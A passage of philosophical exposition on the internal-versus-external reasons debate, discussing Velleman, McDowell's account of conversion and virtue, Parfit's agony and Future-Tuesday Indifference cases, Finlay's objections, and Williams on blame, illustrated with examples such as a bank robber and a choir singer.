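Sobel adds that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or insufficiently orderly. Someone who can't explain why his values give him reasons may have an untidy view of life without contradicting himself. Markovits's argument also faces a difficulty at the start. She told Sobel in conversation that her case for internalism relies on beliefs that not every coherent agent has to share, so she cannot assume that the robber must accept it. She thinks her later arguments work without that assumption.

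Korsgaard asks why a person's ends should matter if the person doesn't. This is still a good question, and her answer may be more satisfying than the subjectivist's, but the robber can reject her answer without contradicting himself.

### An aim that every action has

Velleman proposes that everyone who acts shares at least one motive. He starts with belief. If we treat a claim as true for the sake of argument, we are assuming it, and if we do so for amusement, we are imagining it. We believe it only if we, or our cognitive faculties, treat it as true with the aim of getting the truth right. Evidence is therefore a reason for anyone who is forming beliefs on a subject, whatever else he wants. Someone without that aim isn't forming beliefs about the subject, so he isn't being irrational if he ignores the evidence.

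Chess is similar. A player may have a reason to sacrifice a pawn whatever his style of play. Even someone who wants a sensitive eight-year-old to beat him has to keep playing the game to lose it. If he starts moving the pieces aimlessly, he has stopped playing, and reasons for sacrificing pawns no longer apply to him.

Velleman looks for a comparable aim in action. Suppose a child knocks a glass off a table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you realise what is happening. The movement has a goal, but it is only a reflex. Now suppose an older child picks up the glass and tells you to catch it. You make the same movement, but this time you direct it. Velleman thinks the difference lies in a further aim, conscious control of what you are doing, which he calls autonomy. This aim holds you back until you accept that you are going to catch the glass, and then strengthens your motive for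 catching it, because doing what you expected to do keeps you in control.

On this theory, your desire to save the glass helps to move your hand, but your reason is your recognition of that desire, which lets you know what you would be doing if you reached out. Reasons for action would then depend on an inclination, as internal reasons do, but every agent has this inclination, so having unusual desires would not exempt anyone. Velleman concludes that the choice between internal and external reasons is a false one.

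This argument depends on whether action really has this aim, and many ordinary actions seem too casual to involve it. Velleman replies that he is describing action in its fullest form, not everything we loosely call an action. A greater difficulty for anyone hoping to defend morality is that the aim has so little content. Velleman suggests that considerations unrelated to a person's desires might also help her control what she does, but he doesn't show that moral considerations are among them, and a robber who has planned his crime for months may control his behaviour better than the people he robs.

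We could try to build more into the idea of an agent, such as some respect for other people. But then the robber could ask why he should be an agent in that sense. David Enoch has pressed this question by inventing the "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except pursue the supposedly essential aim. Velleman can reply that acting is much harder to give up than chess. That is a good reply if nobody can act without the aim, but the robber seems able to act without caring about the clerk.

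## McDowell on conversion, upbringing and virtue

Korsgaard, Smith, Markovits and Velleman looked for something in the robber that would lead him to care about the clerk if he thought clearly enough. John McDowell thinks externalists don't need to find any such thing. In *Might there be external reasons?*, McDowell (1995) starts from the fact that ethical considerations can fail to move a person. He thinks such a person need not be reasoning badly and may still have ethical reasons.

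McDowell accepts most of Williams's argument. He agrees that coming to believe in an external reason would give Owen Wingrave a new motive, and that this helps the externalist only if Owen comes to believe it because he is considering the matter correctly. According to Moezzi's *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*, McDowell even agrees that externalists can't invent a use of reason that would move people regardless of what they already cared about.

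McDowell rejects a single step in *Internal and external reasons*, where Williams says that the externalist will have to explain "considering the matter aright" as deliberating correctly. McDowell sees no need for this, since people can arrive at a correct view without reasoning from what they wanted before. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a thesis from Durham University, quotes his description of the change as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". If he is right, it doesn't matter that no deliberative route leads from Owen's motives to enlisting.

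People ordinarily acquire new concerns through upbringing. McDowell thinks that children acquire a way of seeing things and a set of concerns together. For example, when a small boy grabs a toy from his sister, his father makes him give it back and look at her face. After many such corrections, the boy shares without prompting and notices when another child has nobody to play with. He did not arrive at this concern by deliberating from the motives he had as a toddler, and few people would think less of it for that reason.

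People who miss this training, or are trained badly, may later need what McDowell calls conversion to make up for it. Conversion is an intelligible change in what moves a person that does not consist in discovering internal reasons he had overlooked. McDowell asks why we should not say that a convert who now considers things aright has become aware of reasons he had all along.

### Learning to hear twelve-tone music

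McDowell remarks that it would be odd to call people irrational for finding no reason to listen to twelve-tone music, even if we think such reasons exist. Composers of this music arrange the twelve notes of the chromatic scale in a fixed order and build the piece from that series. The tune has no home note to return to, and many listeners hear only wrong notes.

Suppose Ruth's choir takes on a twelve-tone piece, and she hates it. The conductor tells her it is worth listening to. She has no false beliefs about it, and when she imagines the concert vividly, she wants to stay at home. She keeps going to rehearsals because she likes the other altos. Around the tenth week, she hears that the basses are singing her line upside down. After that, chords that had merely sounded wrong begin to sound tense or calm, and she buys a recording.

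Ruth can now say what there is to listen for, and it was already in the music in the first week. McDowell would therefore say that the conductor was right and that she had a reason to listen even then. She had an internal reason to attend rehearsals, but it was to spend time with the altos.

When Ruth discovered that she loved singing, an internalist could say that she had learned something about herself. This time she also seems to have learned something about the piece. The internalist can reply that a musicologist who can't bear twelve-tone music might see from the score that the line returns upside down, yet have no reason to listen to it. So perhaps the fact gives Ruth a reason only because she now responds to it. McDowell would say that the musicologist knows about the pattern but doesn't hear what is good about it. The example suggests that there is more to hear, but an internalist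 can still deny it.

### Scrooge and the robber

*How Moral Knowledge Motivates* gives Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, as a moral case. Scrooge is so insensitive that he doesn't even care that his meanness makes him miserable. There is nothing wrong with his reasoning, and he is an excellent businessman. The spirits who visit him on Christmas Eve mostly show him scenes, including his lonely childhood and his clerk's family at dinner. By morning he wants to raise the clerk's wages, and he would hardly say that the family's poverty had only just become a reason to do so.

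Williams could use the example of Scrooge to support his view, because the spirits get Scrooge to remember and imagine, and Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation. Scrooge weeps when he sees himself as a boy, so his motivational set (S) already contained something that deliberation could start from.

The robber is a clearer case if we stipulate that nothing he could remember or imagine would make him care about the bank clerk. The prison governor assigns him to the hospital wing, where at first he washes dying men only because he has to. Years later, he can't see a frightened person without wanting to help, and he thinks the clerk's terror was, even then, a reason to put down the gun. McDowell can agree, although no sound deliberation would have brought the robber to this view on the day of the robbery.

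### Who considers the matter aright?

McDowell's standard is the *phronimos*, Aristotle's name for a person of practical wisdom, who has all the virtues and judges well what to do. *Virtue, Reason, and Principle* credits McDowell with going further than other philosophers in explaining and defending an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In his earlier essay *Virtue and Reason*, he describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and calls it "a sort of perceptual capacity". A kind person gains knowledge through this sensitivity, as when she sees that the new man at work has nobody to eat with. She needn't be able to put what she knows into words, or even have the concept of kindness.

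*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) discusses another of McDowell's ideas, that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. On McDowell's view, the money in a bank is no reason at all to rob it when doing so would terrify the clerk, so a virtuous person who sees that terror for what it is doesn't weigh the money against it. Most of us would say instead that the money is some reason to rob the bank and that the clerk's terror is a much stronger reason not to.

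The clerk's terror is a reason for the robber to stop if someone who saw the situation correctly would respond to it as one. People see situations correctly if they have had a proper upbringing or something that made up for the lack of one. But an upbringing is proper because it teaches people to see situations correctly.

This is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons reports that critics have called conditions of this kind trivial. If we define a virtuous person as someone who is moved by every reason there is, then she would be moved by any reason the robber has, but we still don't know which reasons those are. This is why philosophers usually count McDowell as an externalist, even though he connects reasons with the motives of an ideal person.

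McDowell can accept the circle because he is not trying to define reasons in other terms. For him, saying that someone was well brought up and saying that she considers things aright are the same assessment. If anyone challenges it, we have to defend it by ethical argument, for instance about what the clerk is going through and why it matters. He thinks it is a mistake to ask for a procedure that would certify the right answers and that people could follow whatever their outlook. No procedure will prove to someone with no ear for music that Ruth's conductor hears more, but we don't conclude that everyone hears equally well.

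McDowell also accuses Williams of psychologism. The term usually means treating the laws of logic as laws of how people in fact think, which makes it hard to explain how everyone could be reasoning badly. McDowell believes that Williams similarly ties what a person has reason to do too closely to the motives they happen to have. The comparison does not entirely favour McDowell, because anyone can check a proof against the stated rules of logic, but there are no such rules for checking a virtuous person's judgment.

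### Reasons that only imperfect people have

Williams published his reply in the same volume. One of his objections was that people who fall short of virtue have some reasons a virtuous person lacks. Aristotle's virtuous person is temperate, so he can enjoy a glass of wine and not want another. A man who knows he can't stop at one glass has a good reason to refuse the first. If we work out his reasons by asking what would move a temperate man, we miss this one and commit the conditional fallacy, as in the case of the angry squash player.

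McDowell can answer this objection by asking what a virtuous person would recognise as a reason *for this man*, rather than what would move her in his place. To consider the matter aright, she must take his inability to stop into account. This is Smith's advice model with a virtuous adviser instead of a rational one. It also fits the comparison with perception, since we often see what a friend's situation requires of him more clearly than he does.

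But the answer makes conversion less important. Conversion was supposed to explain how people can come to act on reasons they couldn't see. If the drinker became fully temperate, he would lose his reason to refuse the wine, so to act on that reason he has to recognise his weakness while he still has it. Many drinkers do this, though most of them would rather be sober and so have an internal reason anyway.

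Pettit and Smith, whose use of the advice model Tubert criticised, presented the model as a defence of external reasons in *External reasons* (2006), a chapter in a collection of essays on McDowell. McDowell replied in the same collection with *Response to Pettit and Smith* (2006).

Their approach avoids McDowell's circle, because an adviser who is only a more rational version of the person doesn't have to be virtuous. For the same reason, it gives less support to the claim that the robber has a reason to stop. His more rational self might care only about his own comfort. McDowell's virtuous adviser would tell him to put down the gun, but the robber could ask why he should listen to her.

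### A statement about nobody in particular

Williams's other objection rests on his demand that when we attribute a reason to someone, we say something special about that person. In a passage Moezzi quotes, he freely admitted that this makes such statements partly about psychology. Suppose instead that "the robber has a reason to stop" means that anyone who deliberated correctly would be motivated to stop in these circumstances. Then we seem to be saying only that a better person would act otherwise. Williams could agree with that and still deny that the robber has a reason to stop.

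McDowell can partly answer by pointing to the robber's circumstances. The robber is holding the gun and can lower it, so the clerk's terror is a reason for him, and not the customers lying on the floor, to lower it. Similarly, a husband who has seen evidence of his wife's affair has a reason to believe in it, whatever sort of person he is. Williams wants a statement about the robber's reasons to single him out by his motives as well.

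Williams wanted to know how a statement about the robber's reasons differs from other things we might say about him, such as that he is cruel, if it isn't about his motives. McDowell could say that "cruel" describes the robber, while the statement about his reasons directs his attention to the clerk, whose terror he will see differently if he ever changes. This is a real difference, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped the statement would have some force for the robber as he is now.

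Moezzi objects that conversion gives a person only a new motive and therefore a new internal reason. That is true after the conversion, but McDowell's claim is about the reasons a person has before it. A more serious problem for McDowell is that Williams drew no fixed line between rational thought and conversion, so he can treat many conversions, such as Scrooge's, as deliberation. McDowell then needs cases like the robber's, in which imagination would have achieved nothing, but these are also the cases in which it is hardest to tell insight from indoctrination.

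### Converted to a bad cause

Karl is a postman who is friendly with everyone on his round. After a lonely year, he joins a political movement for the company, though it wants to drive one of the families on his street out of the country. He sings the songs and makes friends. Within a few months he has only contempt for the family, and he is ashamed of having been kind to them. He says that his eyes are open now and that the reasons were there all along.

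Karl's experience feels the same to him as the robber's does to the robber, and neither man reasoned his way to his new outlook. McDowell can't reject Karl's conversion for being non-rational, since he thinks even a good upbringing is partly non-rational.

Christopher Cowley, who defends Williams, uses Owen Wingrave to raise a similar doubt. In his example, as *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* describes it, Owen eventually enlists and admits that his grandfather was right all along. Cowley thinks Owen has simply changed his mind, because in his earlier state he could not have accepted what his grandfather said. Owen then goes into battle, finds out how nasty it is, and changes his mind again. An externalist may want to say that Owen has now discovered the truth, but Cowley asks how she can be confident that this discovery is final.

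The thesis replies that she doesn't have to be certain. People can revise their views about reasons as they do about anything else, and there can be a truth about Owen's reasons even if he is never certain of it. He may not even be contradicting himself, because he could count the horror of battle as a reason against enlisting while still counting the family tradition as a reason for it. This answers Cowley's question about certainty, but Owen still needs a way to tell which of his two changes of mind, if either, was an improvement.

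Wang Huaping (2023), in *外在理由与伦理生活* (*External Reasons and Ethical Life*), tries to explain how a belief acquired through conversion could be justified. Wang borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between what a whole person does, such as deliberating, and what goes on in subpersonal systems such as the visual system. Wang compares conversion to looking at a drawing of a duck and suddenly seeing a rabbit. A small movement of the eyes changes how the visual system processes the lines, and the viewer is aware only of the result. Similarly, a friend's advice might shift someone's attention so that he sees a reason he had missed.

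Wang asks whether such a belief is any better than religious faith, since the convert can't offer an argument for it. His answer relies on what Tyler Burge calls perceptual entitlement. If you see a red triangle, you are entitled to believe it is there, even if all you can say in support is that you see it. Wang thinks a convert is entitled to his belief about reasons in the same way. A good upbringing gives people the ability to see reasons, a fixed belief may block that ability, and conversion removes the block.

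This explains how a person could change his outlook without deliberating, but it doesn't help with Karl. The drawing can be seen equally well as a duck or a rabbit, and neither is correct. We trust people who report red triangles because we can check their eyesight in other ways. If Karl's new way of seeing the family entitles him to his belief, entitlement is worth very little. To deny that he is entitled to it, we need to know that his ability to see reasons is defective. Wang would presumably say that it is, and he would have to defend that claim on ethical grounds.

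Wang also answers Dean Lubin, who agrees with Williams that McDowell's account of reasons is not about the agent. Wang replies that a belief about someone's reasons comes from a perceptual process, not from deliberation. But Williams was asking what a statement about someone's reasons means, and describing how people come to believe such a statement doesn't answer that question.

Even if conversion is not deliberation, the convert's old motives might unconsciously produce his new belief, which would make his reason internal. Wang replies that motives would then have to influence perception, and that on the prevailing view perception is largely insulated from them. This reply is a little awkward to combine with the claim that upbringing trains people to perceive reasons, because upbringing also shapes their motives. Wang could say that years of training alter perception in ways that a passing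 wish can't.

He adds that belief can produce a motive by itself, and cites an example of Anscombe's. A man over sixty believes that a certain vitamin is good for people his age, that tripe is full of it, and that the plate in front of him has tripe on it, and he concludes that he will eat some. None of his premises mentions a desire. But Williams's patient could accept similar premises about his medicine and still not take it, so an internalist will suspect that the man wants to stay healthy.

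Some practical tests separate Karl from Ruth. Ruth can teach a newcomer to hear the returning line, and she becomes surer the more closely she listens. Karl has to avoid the family, because an afternoon with them might undo his conversion. If the movement lied to him about the family, his hatred rests on false beliefs, and Williams can dismiss it as easily as McDowell can.

The tests fail if Karl knows all the facts, spends the afternoon in the kitchen, and still finds that the family's suffering no longer matters to him. He is the reverse of the robber, who came to care about other people's fear. For Williams, each man's motives have changed, but neither man has necessarily discovered or lost sight of anything. McDowell can say that the robber has learned to see something and that Karl has stopped seeing it. Most people would agree with McDowell because they already think that suffering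 matters, not because of anything in the theory of conversion, which Karl could also use to claim that he is the one who sees clearly.

This would not trouble McDowell, since he never promised an argument that would work on Karl. He asks whether there *might* be external reasons, and he makes a good case that Williams failed to rule them out. But the Wingraves could also use his position, by saying that Owen read the wrong books at an impressionable age and would see the point of enlisting if he had been brought up better. Williams could answer them by pointing to what Owen cares about, while McDowell would have to argue with them about whether military honour is worth dying for.

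## Parfit's cases of agony and indifference

Like McDowell, Derek Parfit held that people have reasons whatever their motives. His main example is the reason each of us has to avoid being in agony later, which has nothing to do with morality or upbringing.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which our desires and aims provide all our reasons for acting, with value-based theories, on which facts about what is good or worth achieving provide them. He accepted a value-based theory. On this view, even Ronnie's reason to go to the party is something good about going, such as the fact that he would enjoy it, rather than his desire to dance. Parfit (1997) had already suggested in *Reasons and motivation* that we should regard all reasons as external.

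### Normative force and motivating force

Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), accuses Williams and many others of confusing normative force with motivating force. A consideration has normative force if it counts in favour of an act, and motivating force if it moves people to act. Someone who realises that he must jump from a burning building to save his life still has to decide to jump. If he is irrational he may stay where he is, but his failure to act doesn't weaken his reason to jump.

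Williams could accept this example, since the man wants to live and a sound deliberative route leads from that wish to leaving by the window. He and Parfit disagree about people whom no deliberation would move. Williams described a man who maltreats his wife and would continue however well he reasoned. He asked what we add by saying that this man has a reason to treat her better, when we could just say that it would be better if he did. Parfit replies that we add the claim that the man has such a reason. He thinks this is the only possible answer, because we can explain the concept of a reason only by using other normative concepts.

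Williams also asked what effect external reasons would have on someone like a fanatical Nazi. Parfit thinks this is the wrong test. When we believe that other people have reasons, he writes, "Our aim is, not influence, but truth." He argues that we could equally ask what effect the wrongness of the Nazis' acts had on them. It may have had none, but they still acted wrongly.

Parfit concedes that Williams had a real target, since many philosophers have hoped for moral arguments that nobody could resist. The young Thomas Nagel, for example, believed that ethics was objective but still tried to rest it on motives that no one could escape. Wittgenstein said that an absolute good would be one that everybody would necessarily bring about, or feel guilty for not bringing about, and called it a chimera. Parfit agrees that nothing has this power, but denies that reasons would need it.

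He is right that a claim about the violent husband's reasons can be meaningful even if it would not move the husband, but that does not show the claim is true.

### Did they mean the same thing by "reason"?

Parfit begins *Normativity* with a story that the philosopher Richard Hare told about a young Swiss guest. The guest had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare got him to agree that when we say something matters, we express somebody's concern about it. The young man was concerned about several things, so he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered, and the next morning he ate a hearty breakfast. Parfit comments that Hare does not understand one use of the word "matters", in which suffering would matter even if nobody were concerned about it.

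He suspects something similar of Williams, who found it "quite obscure" what an external reason statement could mean. According to the view Parfit calls Analytical Internalism, "the husband has a reason to treat his wife better" means that he would be motivated to do so if he deliberated rationally on the facts. Anyone who held this view would be baffled by a speaker who said that the husband had a reason but that no deliberation would ever move him. Other internalists think that the husband has a reason only if he would be motivated in this way, but not that the two statements mean the same thing, so they would understand the speaker and disagree.

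Parfit finds passages in Williams that point each way. In 1995 Williams wrote that the internalist model gives the sense of "A has a reason to φ", which sounds like Analytical Internalism. If he meant this strictly, he and Parfit were not contradicting each other about the husband, because they used "reason" for different concepts. Parfit thought the dispute still mattered. He thought that Williams's concept was too weak to be fully normative, and that someone who had only this concept could not ask whether the husband has a reason in Parfit's sense.

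Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, describes an argument from Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) that resembles the dilemma about whether internal reasons are normative. On this argument, if a desire-based theorist uses "reason" only to mean whatever would fulfil our informed desires, his theory is true by definition and uninformative.

Internalists can answer by using "reason" in Parfit's sense and claiming that nothing counts in favour of a person's act unless it is suitably related to that person's motives. The charge that they lack this concept of a reason then doesn't apply to them, so Parfit needed another argument to show that they are wrong.

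### The agony argument

Suppose Tom has an infected tooth. If he takes antibiotics today, it will heal, and if he doesn't, he will be in agony on Saturday. He knows this, and he remembers what his last infection was like. He pictures Saturday as vividly as he can, reasons without a mistake, and still doesn't care. Nothing he wants gives him a motive to take the antibiotics.

Parfit's argument, applied to Tom, goes like this.

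1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, so Tom has a reason to take the tablets.
2. According to subjective theories, Tom has this reason only if taking the tablets would serve a desire that he has now, or would have now after informed and procedurally rational deliberation.
3. Tom has no such desire and would not acquire one by deliberating in this way.
4. So subjective theories imply that Tom has no reason to take the tablets.
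5. So subjective theories are false.

Parfit intended the argument to apply to Williams as well as to people who think that all reasons come from desires. If Tom has a reason, he is a counterexample even to Williams's 2001 formulation, because no sound deliberative route leads from his existing motivations to acting on that reason.

He resembles Williams's patient, who doesn't want the medicine he needs, but indifference to one's health is much easier to accept than indifference to agony. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that the argument has the same advantage over the usual complaint that subjectivists can't give everyone a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists happily accept that moral reasons depend on what a person cares about, but they would find it much harder to accept this about reasons to avoid future agony. Sobel is a subjectivist himself, but he grants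 the first premise. Parfit makes three arguments against subjectivism in *On What Matters* and calls only this one decisive.

An internalist may want to deny that anyone could be like Tom. Almost anybody who vividly pictured a day of agony would start looking for the tablets, but Parfit needs only one possible exception. The internalist could insist that nobody deliberates soundly until he cares about his future pain. Then sound deliberation would require caring about the right things, and an externalist could demand that it include caring about bank clerks too.

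### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit had described a stranger case in the 1980s, in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as much as anyone, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and has no religious views about the day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as he would on any other day.

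Unlike Tom, the Tuesday man has the concern that other people have, but he makes an absurd exception for Tuesdays. It is therefore harder to say that he doesn't understand what pain is like, or that pain means nothing to him, since he reasons about Wednesday's operation just as we would. He seems to go wrong because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. This looks like a criticism of his desires themselves, not of his beliefs or his logic.

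Some internalists can criticise him too. Michael Smith's demand for coherence counts against an exception for one day, just as it did against Ruth's exception for one street. Hauke, in *Against Subjectivism*, makes the demand in general terms, saying that a rational person treats like cases alike and that Tuesday's pain is like any other. He then imagines that the man becomes consistent by ceasing to care about future pain on any day, like Tom. Hauke thinks this would only make his mistake bigger.

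The demand for coherence also depends on which pains we count as alike. Any two pains differ in some way, if only in date, so we must first decide which differences matter. The man thinks it matters whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. An internalist who tells him that it doesn't is relying on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which Parfit says is a judgement about reasons.

### Does agony come with a desire?

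It seems impossible to be in agony and not want it to stop. Perhaps, then, a subjectivist can explain why agony gives people reasons by appealing to that desire.

Parfit's own description of agony encourages this reply. He thinks that it is bad to have a sensation one intensely dislikes, but that no sensation is bad in itself. He also says that we have no reasons to like or dislike the sensations we do. So his best example of a reason independent of desire depends on an attitude that looks much like a desire. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, had already argued against him and Scanlon that nobody has a plausible way to account for reasons of mere taste without appealing to desires.

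To keep his example, Parfit has to show that disliking a sensation is different from desiring something. He points out that we can dislike only a sensation we are having now, whereas we can want to avoid a pain next week. He also says that desires can be fulfilled but dislikes can't. If I want not to be in pain, my desire is fulfilled when the sensation stops, or when it continues but I no longer mind it.

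Sobel replies that these points distinguish disliking a sensation from one particular desire, the desire not to be in a state one dislikes. Disliking could still be another kind of desire, since desires vary widely. For example, someone with a settled preference for Lagavulin over Talisker doesn't fulfil it once and for all by drinking a glass of Lagavulin. Sobel also thinks subjectivists have a good explanation of why these attitudes give reasons. They should trust desires that are accurately informed about their object, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person feeling it.

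Sobel seems to have the stronger argument, and he reports that Parfit, in conversation, put less weight on the difference between likings and desires. But Sobel's argument accounts for Tom's reason only on Saturday, and Tom has to take the tablets today, when nothing hurts. Parfit stressed this point. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, observes that philosophers mostly agree that a person in agony has a reason to try to stop it, but disagree about whether he necessarily has a reason beforehand to avoid it.

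A subjectivist could hold that future desires, as well as present ones, give us reasons. If the desires Tom will have on Saturday can give him reasons today, he has an excellent reason to take the tablets. Sobel complains that Parfit understands subjectivism surprisingly narrowly, so that his argument, even if it succeeded, would refute fewer theories than we might think.

The subjectivist would have to be careful about which future desires to include. If Owen Wingrave would come to love the army once he had joined it, we don't want that future love to give him a reason to enlist. We can't exclude it by counting only the desires a person will have whatever he does, because that would also exclude Tom's desire for his agony to stop. If he takes the tablets, he will never be in agony or have that desire. But Owen won't have an unsatisfied longing for the army if he stays at home, whereas Tom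 will have a desperate wish that nothing satisfies if he leaves the tablets in the drawer. So we might say that people have a reason to avoid having desires that will be frustrated, but no reason to acquire new ones just to satisfy them.

That principle is reasonable, and it still bases reasons on desires, but not in the way Williams does. Tom doesn't care today how frustrated he will be on Saturday, and no sound deliberation from his present S would make him care, so the reason he now has is external by Williams's definition.

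### A man unlike anyone we know

Sharon Street defended Parfit's Tuesday man in a 2009 paper subtitled *Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters*. Her eccentrics have bizarre values but make no mistake by their own standards. She argues that such people would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our first reactions to them. When we hear about Tom, we may picture an ordinary man who is being foolish about his teeth and will soon regret it. Such a man does have a reason to take the tablets.

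The Tuesday man becomes harder to judge when we fill in the details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts a passage in which Street considers what happens if the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier and later selves then effectively work against each other. On Monday he makes sure that nobody can cancel the operation, and on Tuesday he desperately wants it cancelled. He then treats his Tuesday self rather as the robber treats the clerk. We may be reacting to the cruelty of this, and an internalist can agree that it is cruel.

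We could suppose instead that he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. But then he is not in agony on Parfit's account, because agony requires intense dislike. Or he might hate every minute of Tuesday and still never regret having chosen it. That version avoids both problems, but few people could say with confidence what it would be like to be him.

Parfit can answer this with what he says about Williams's patient. He says the patient has reasons to care about his future and doesn't lose them by failing to care, because they are reasons for *caring*. The same would be true of Tom. On this view, Tom's oddness doesn't matter, because his reason comes from what Saturday will be like, and Saturday will be as bad for him as for anyone.

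This doesn't show that our reactions to Tom are reliable, but milder cases suggest they are not worthless. Shemmer mentions health insurance and bad diets as present choices that affect our future selves. A student who truly doesn't care what happens to her at seventy is somewhat like Tom, and many of us have met someone who claims to be like that. Most of us think she has some reason to look after herself, though we are probably less certain of it than we are about Tom's toothache, which gives Street some support.

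### Accepting the conclusion

An internalist can also accept that Tom has no reason to take the tablets and explain why this sounds so wrong. As with Williams's patient, we naturally suspect that he does care, or when we say he has a reason, we may mean only that *we* have a reason to want him to take the tablets.

The internalist conclusion is still hard to accept. Suppose that Tom's dentist is fond of him. She has an internal reason to spare him Saturday's agony, while Tom, who will suffer it, has none. Internalists may call this merely surprising, since other people often care about us more than we care about ourselves, but many internalists would be surprised enough to look for another reply.

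Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, argues that a reason explains what would be good about an act, and that an act can be good for any end, whether or not the agent has that end. The tablets would prevent agony, which explains why taking them would be good for Tom's comfort. So the dentist is right when she says that there is a reason for him to take them. Finlay denies only that this reason matters in the way Parfit wants. Similarly, the rules of etiquette provide reasons to mind one's manners, but a man who rightly wants to offend his company would ordinarily say that there is no reason at all for him to mind his manners.

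This explains more of what people say than Williams's theory does, because Tom's dentist doesn't have to be wrong or bluffing. It would not satisfy Parfit, who didn't think that Tom's agony or the Swiss guest's despair matters only to people who are concerned about it. On Finlay's account, Tom can agree that there is a reason to take the tablets and still ask why he should heed it any more than a rule about fish knives.

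### Reasons that nobody can explain

If Parfit is right, Tom should take the tablets because agony is bad, and this has no further explanation. Finlay thinks the main objection to Parfit's view is that it makes reasons unlike anything else in the world and leaves their authority unexplained.

Finlay argues that it isn't enough to say that external reasons could move people. Perhaps a belief about reasons can cause a desire, but almost any thought could cause a desire in somebody. He imagines Annie, who always wants to jump off a cliff when she thinks of horses. Horses are not a reason for her to jump. A reason has to be something that *ought* to move her, and internalists can explain why it ought to by connecting her reasons to concerns she already has. Parfit says that certain facts have a special property, which he can't define and which may have no connection with anything she cares about.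 Finlay asks why she should let that property guide her.

Parfit admits most of this. He says truths about reasons, if there are any, are very unusual. We can't test them by experiment or derive them from laws of nature, and it is not obvious how they fit into a scientific view of the world. We can explain that many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but we can't say what makes suffering bad.

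Parfit replies that we should have expected this. Normative concepts form a fundamental category, as concepts of time, logic and possibility do. Nobody can explain what "earlier" means to someone without using other words about time, and we don't conclude that nothing is earlier than anything else. He also compares truths about reasons with arithmetic. An empiricist might say that 5 + 3 is 8 because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8. The empiricist might add that if arithmetical truths were not necessary, people would calculate as before and we would notice no difference. Parfit answers that no such world is possible. Similarly, he thinks that if suffering is bad, there could not be a world in which it felt exactly the same but wasn't bad.

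The comparisons show that a concept can make sense even if we can't define it in other terms. They are less helpful with Finlay's question about authority, because nobody asks us to change our plans merely because one event was earlier than another. Some externalists say the question is confused, since asking why we should heed our reasons is asking for a reason to heed reasons. Finlay thinks the question is reasonable, and takes this as a sign that these externalists' account of reasons is wrong. Disagreements about reasons are also unlike disagreements about sums, because people who get different totals for a column can check it together, while Parfit and the Wingraves have no similar way to check whether agony and family honour both give people reasons.

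Internalists also have to stop explaining somewhere. If Annie asks why serving her concerns counts in favour of an act, they can answer that these are the things she cares about. Parfit would reply that this explains why she is likely to do it, not why she should. The internalists' stopping point is more familiar than Parfit's and requires no new kind of fact, but it leaves Tom with no reason to open the drawer.

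Most people are more certain that Tom should take the tablets than they are of any theory of what reasons are, and Parfit was entitled to rely on this. But Tom's case gives less support to the claim that the clerk has a reason to act differently. As Parfit points out, an externalist can believe that everyone has reasons to care about his own future and still agree with Williams that people who act wrongly may have no reason to act differently.

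## Blaming people who lack the relevant motives

Williams and Parfit disagreed about a man who mistreats his wife and would continue to do so however well he reasoned from what he cares about. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to treat her better. Yet nearly everyone would blame him, and blaming a person for something seems to involve thinking that he had a reason not to do it. Williams took up this problem in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989). It arises because these four claims can't all be true.

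1. If it is apt to blame someone for an act, he had a reason not to do it.
2. All reasons are internal.
3. The husband had no internal reason to treat his wife better.
4. It is apt to blame the husband.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons names Thomas Nagel and Michael Smith among those who think blame implies a reason to act otherwise. Anyone who agrees with them and is sure the husband is to blame can conclude that there are external reasons. An internalist has to say that the husband had a reason after all, that blaming him is a mistake, or that blame doesn't always require a reason.

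In *Why Blame?*, Gardner points out that we often blame people who did have the relevant motive. For example, we say "you only have yourself to blame" to someone who wanted to catch the last train and missed it. So an internalist doesn't have to give up blame altogether. But this doesn't show how an internalist could blame the husband, who never wanted to be kind. Gardner also simply assumes that external reasons exist as well as internal ones.

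### What "he has a reason" would add

Williams imagines telling the husband, whom he calls a hard case, that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. The husband asks what the reason is. When Williams answers that she is his wife, the husband replies that he really doesn't care.

An internalist can still call him selfish and cruel, as she can with the bank robber, and agree that it would be better if he changed.

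But the word "reason" does seem to add something for someone who blames the husband. When we blame him, we suppose that he ignored something he should have taken into account, and we expect him to answer for it. We don't suppose this about a dog when we call it vicious. Williams has to explain how we can blame the husband if nothing in the husband's motives gave him a reason to act differently.

### Blame that comes before the motive

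People sometimes say that someone has a reason in the hope that saying so will help make it true. *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley 2017) quotes Williams's remarks on advice, which often works this way. A friend who tells Ruth that she has most reason to look for a flat for her brother need not believe that her present wishes put this first. The friend may think only that Ruth could come to put it first through sound deliberation, and hope that the advice will direct her attention and imagination.

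Williams thought blame can work in a similar way, through what he called a proleptic mechanism. To treat someone proleptically is to treat him as if he already had some quality, in a way that may help him acquire it. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, gives the example of parents who don't quite trust their teenage son but lend him the car and tell him they do, because this may make him more trustworthy.

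Suppose the husband looks up to his older sister, Anne. On Williams's account, her blame could work like this.

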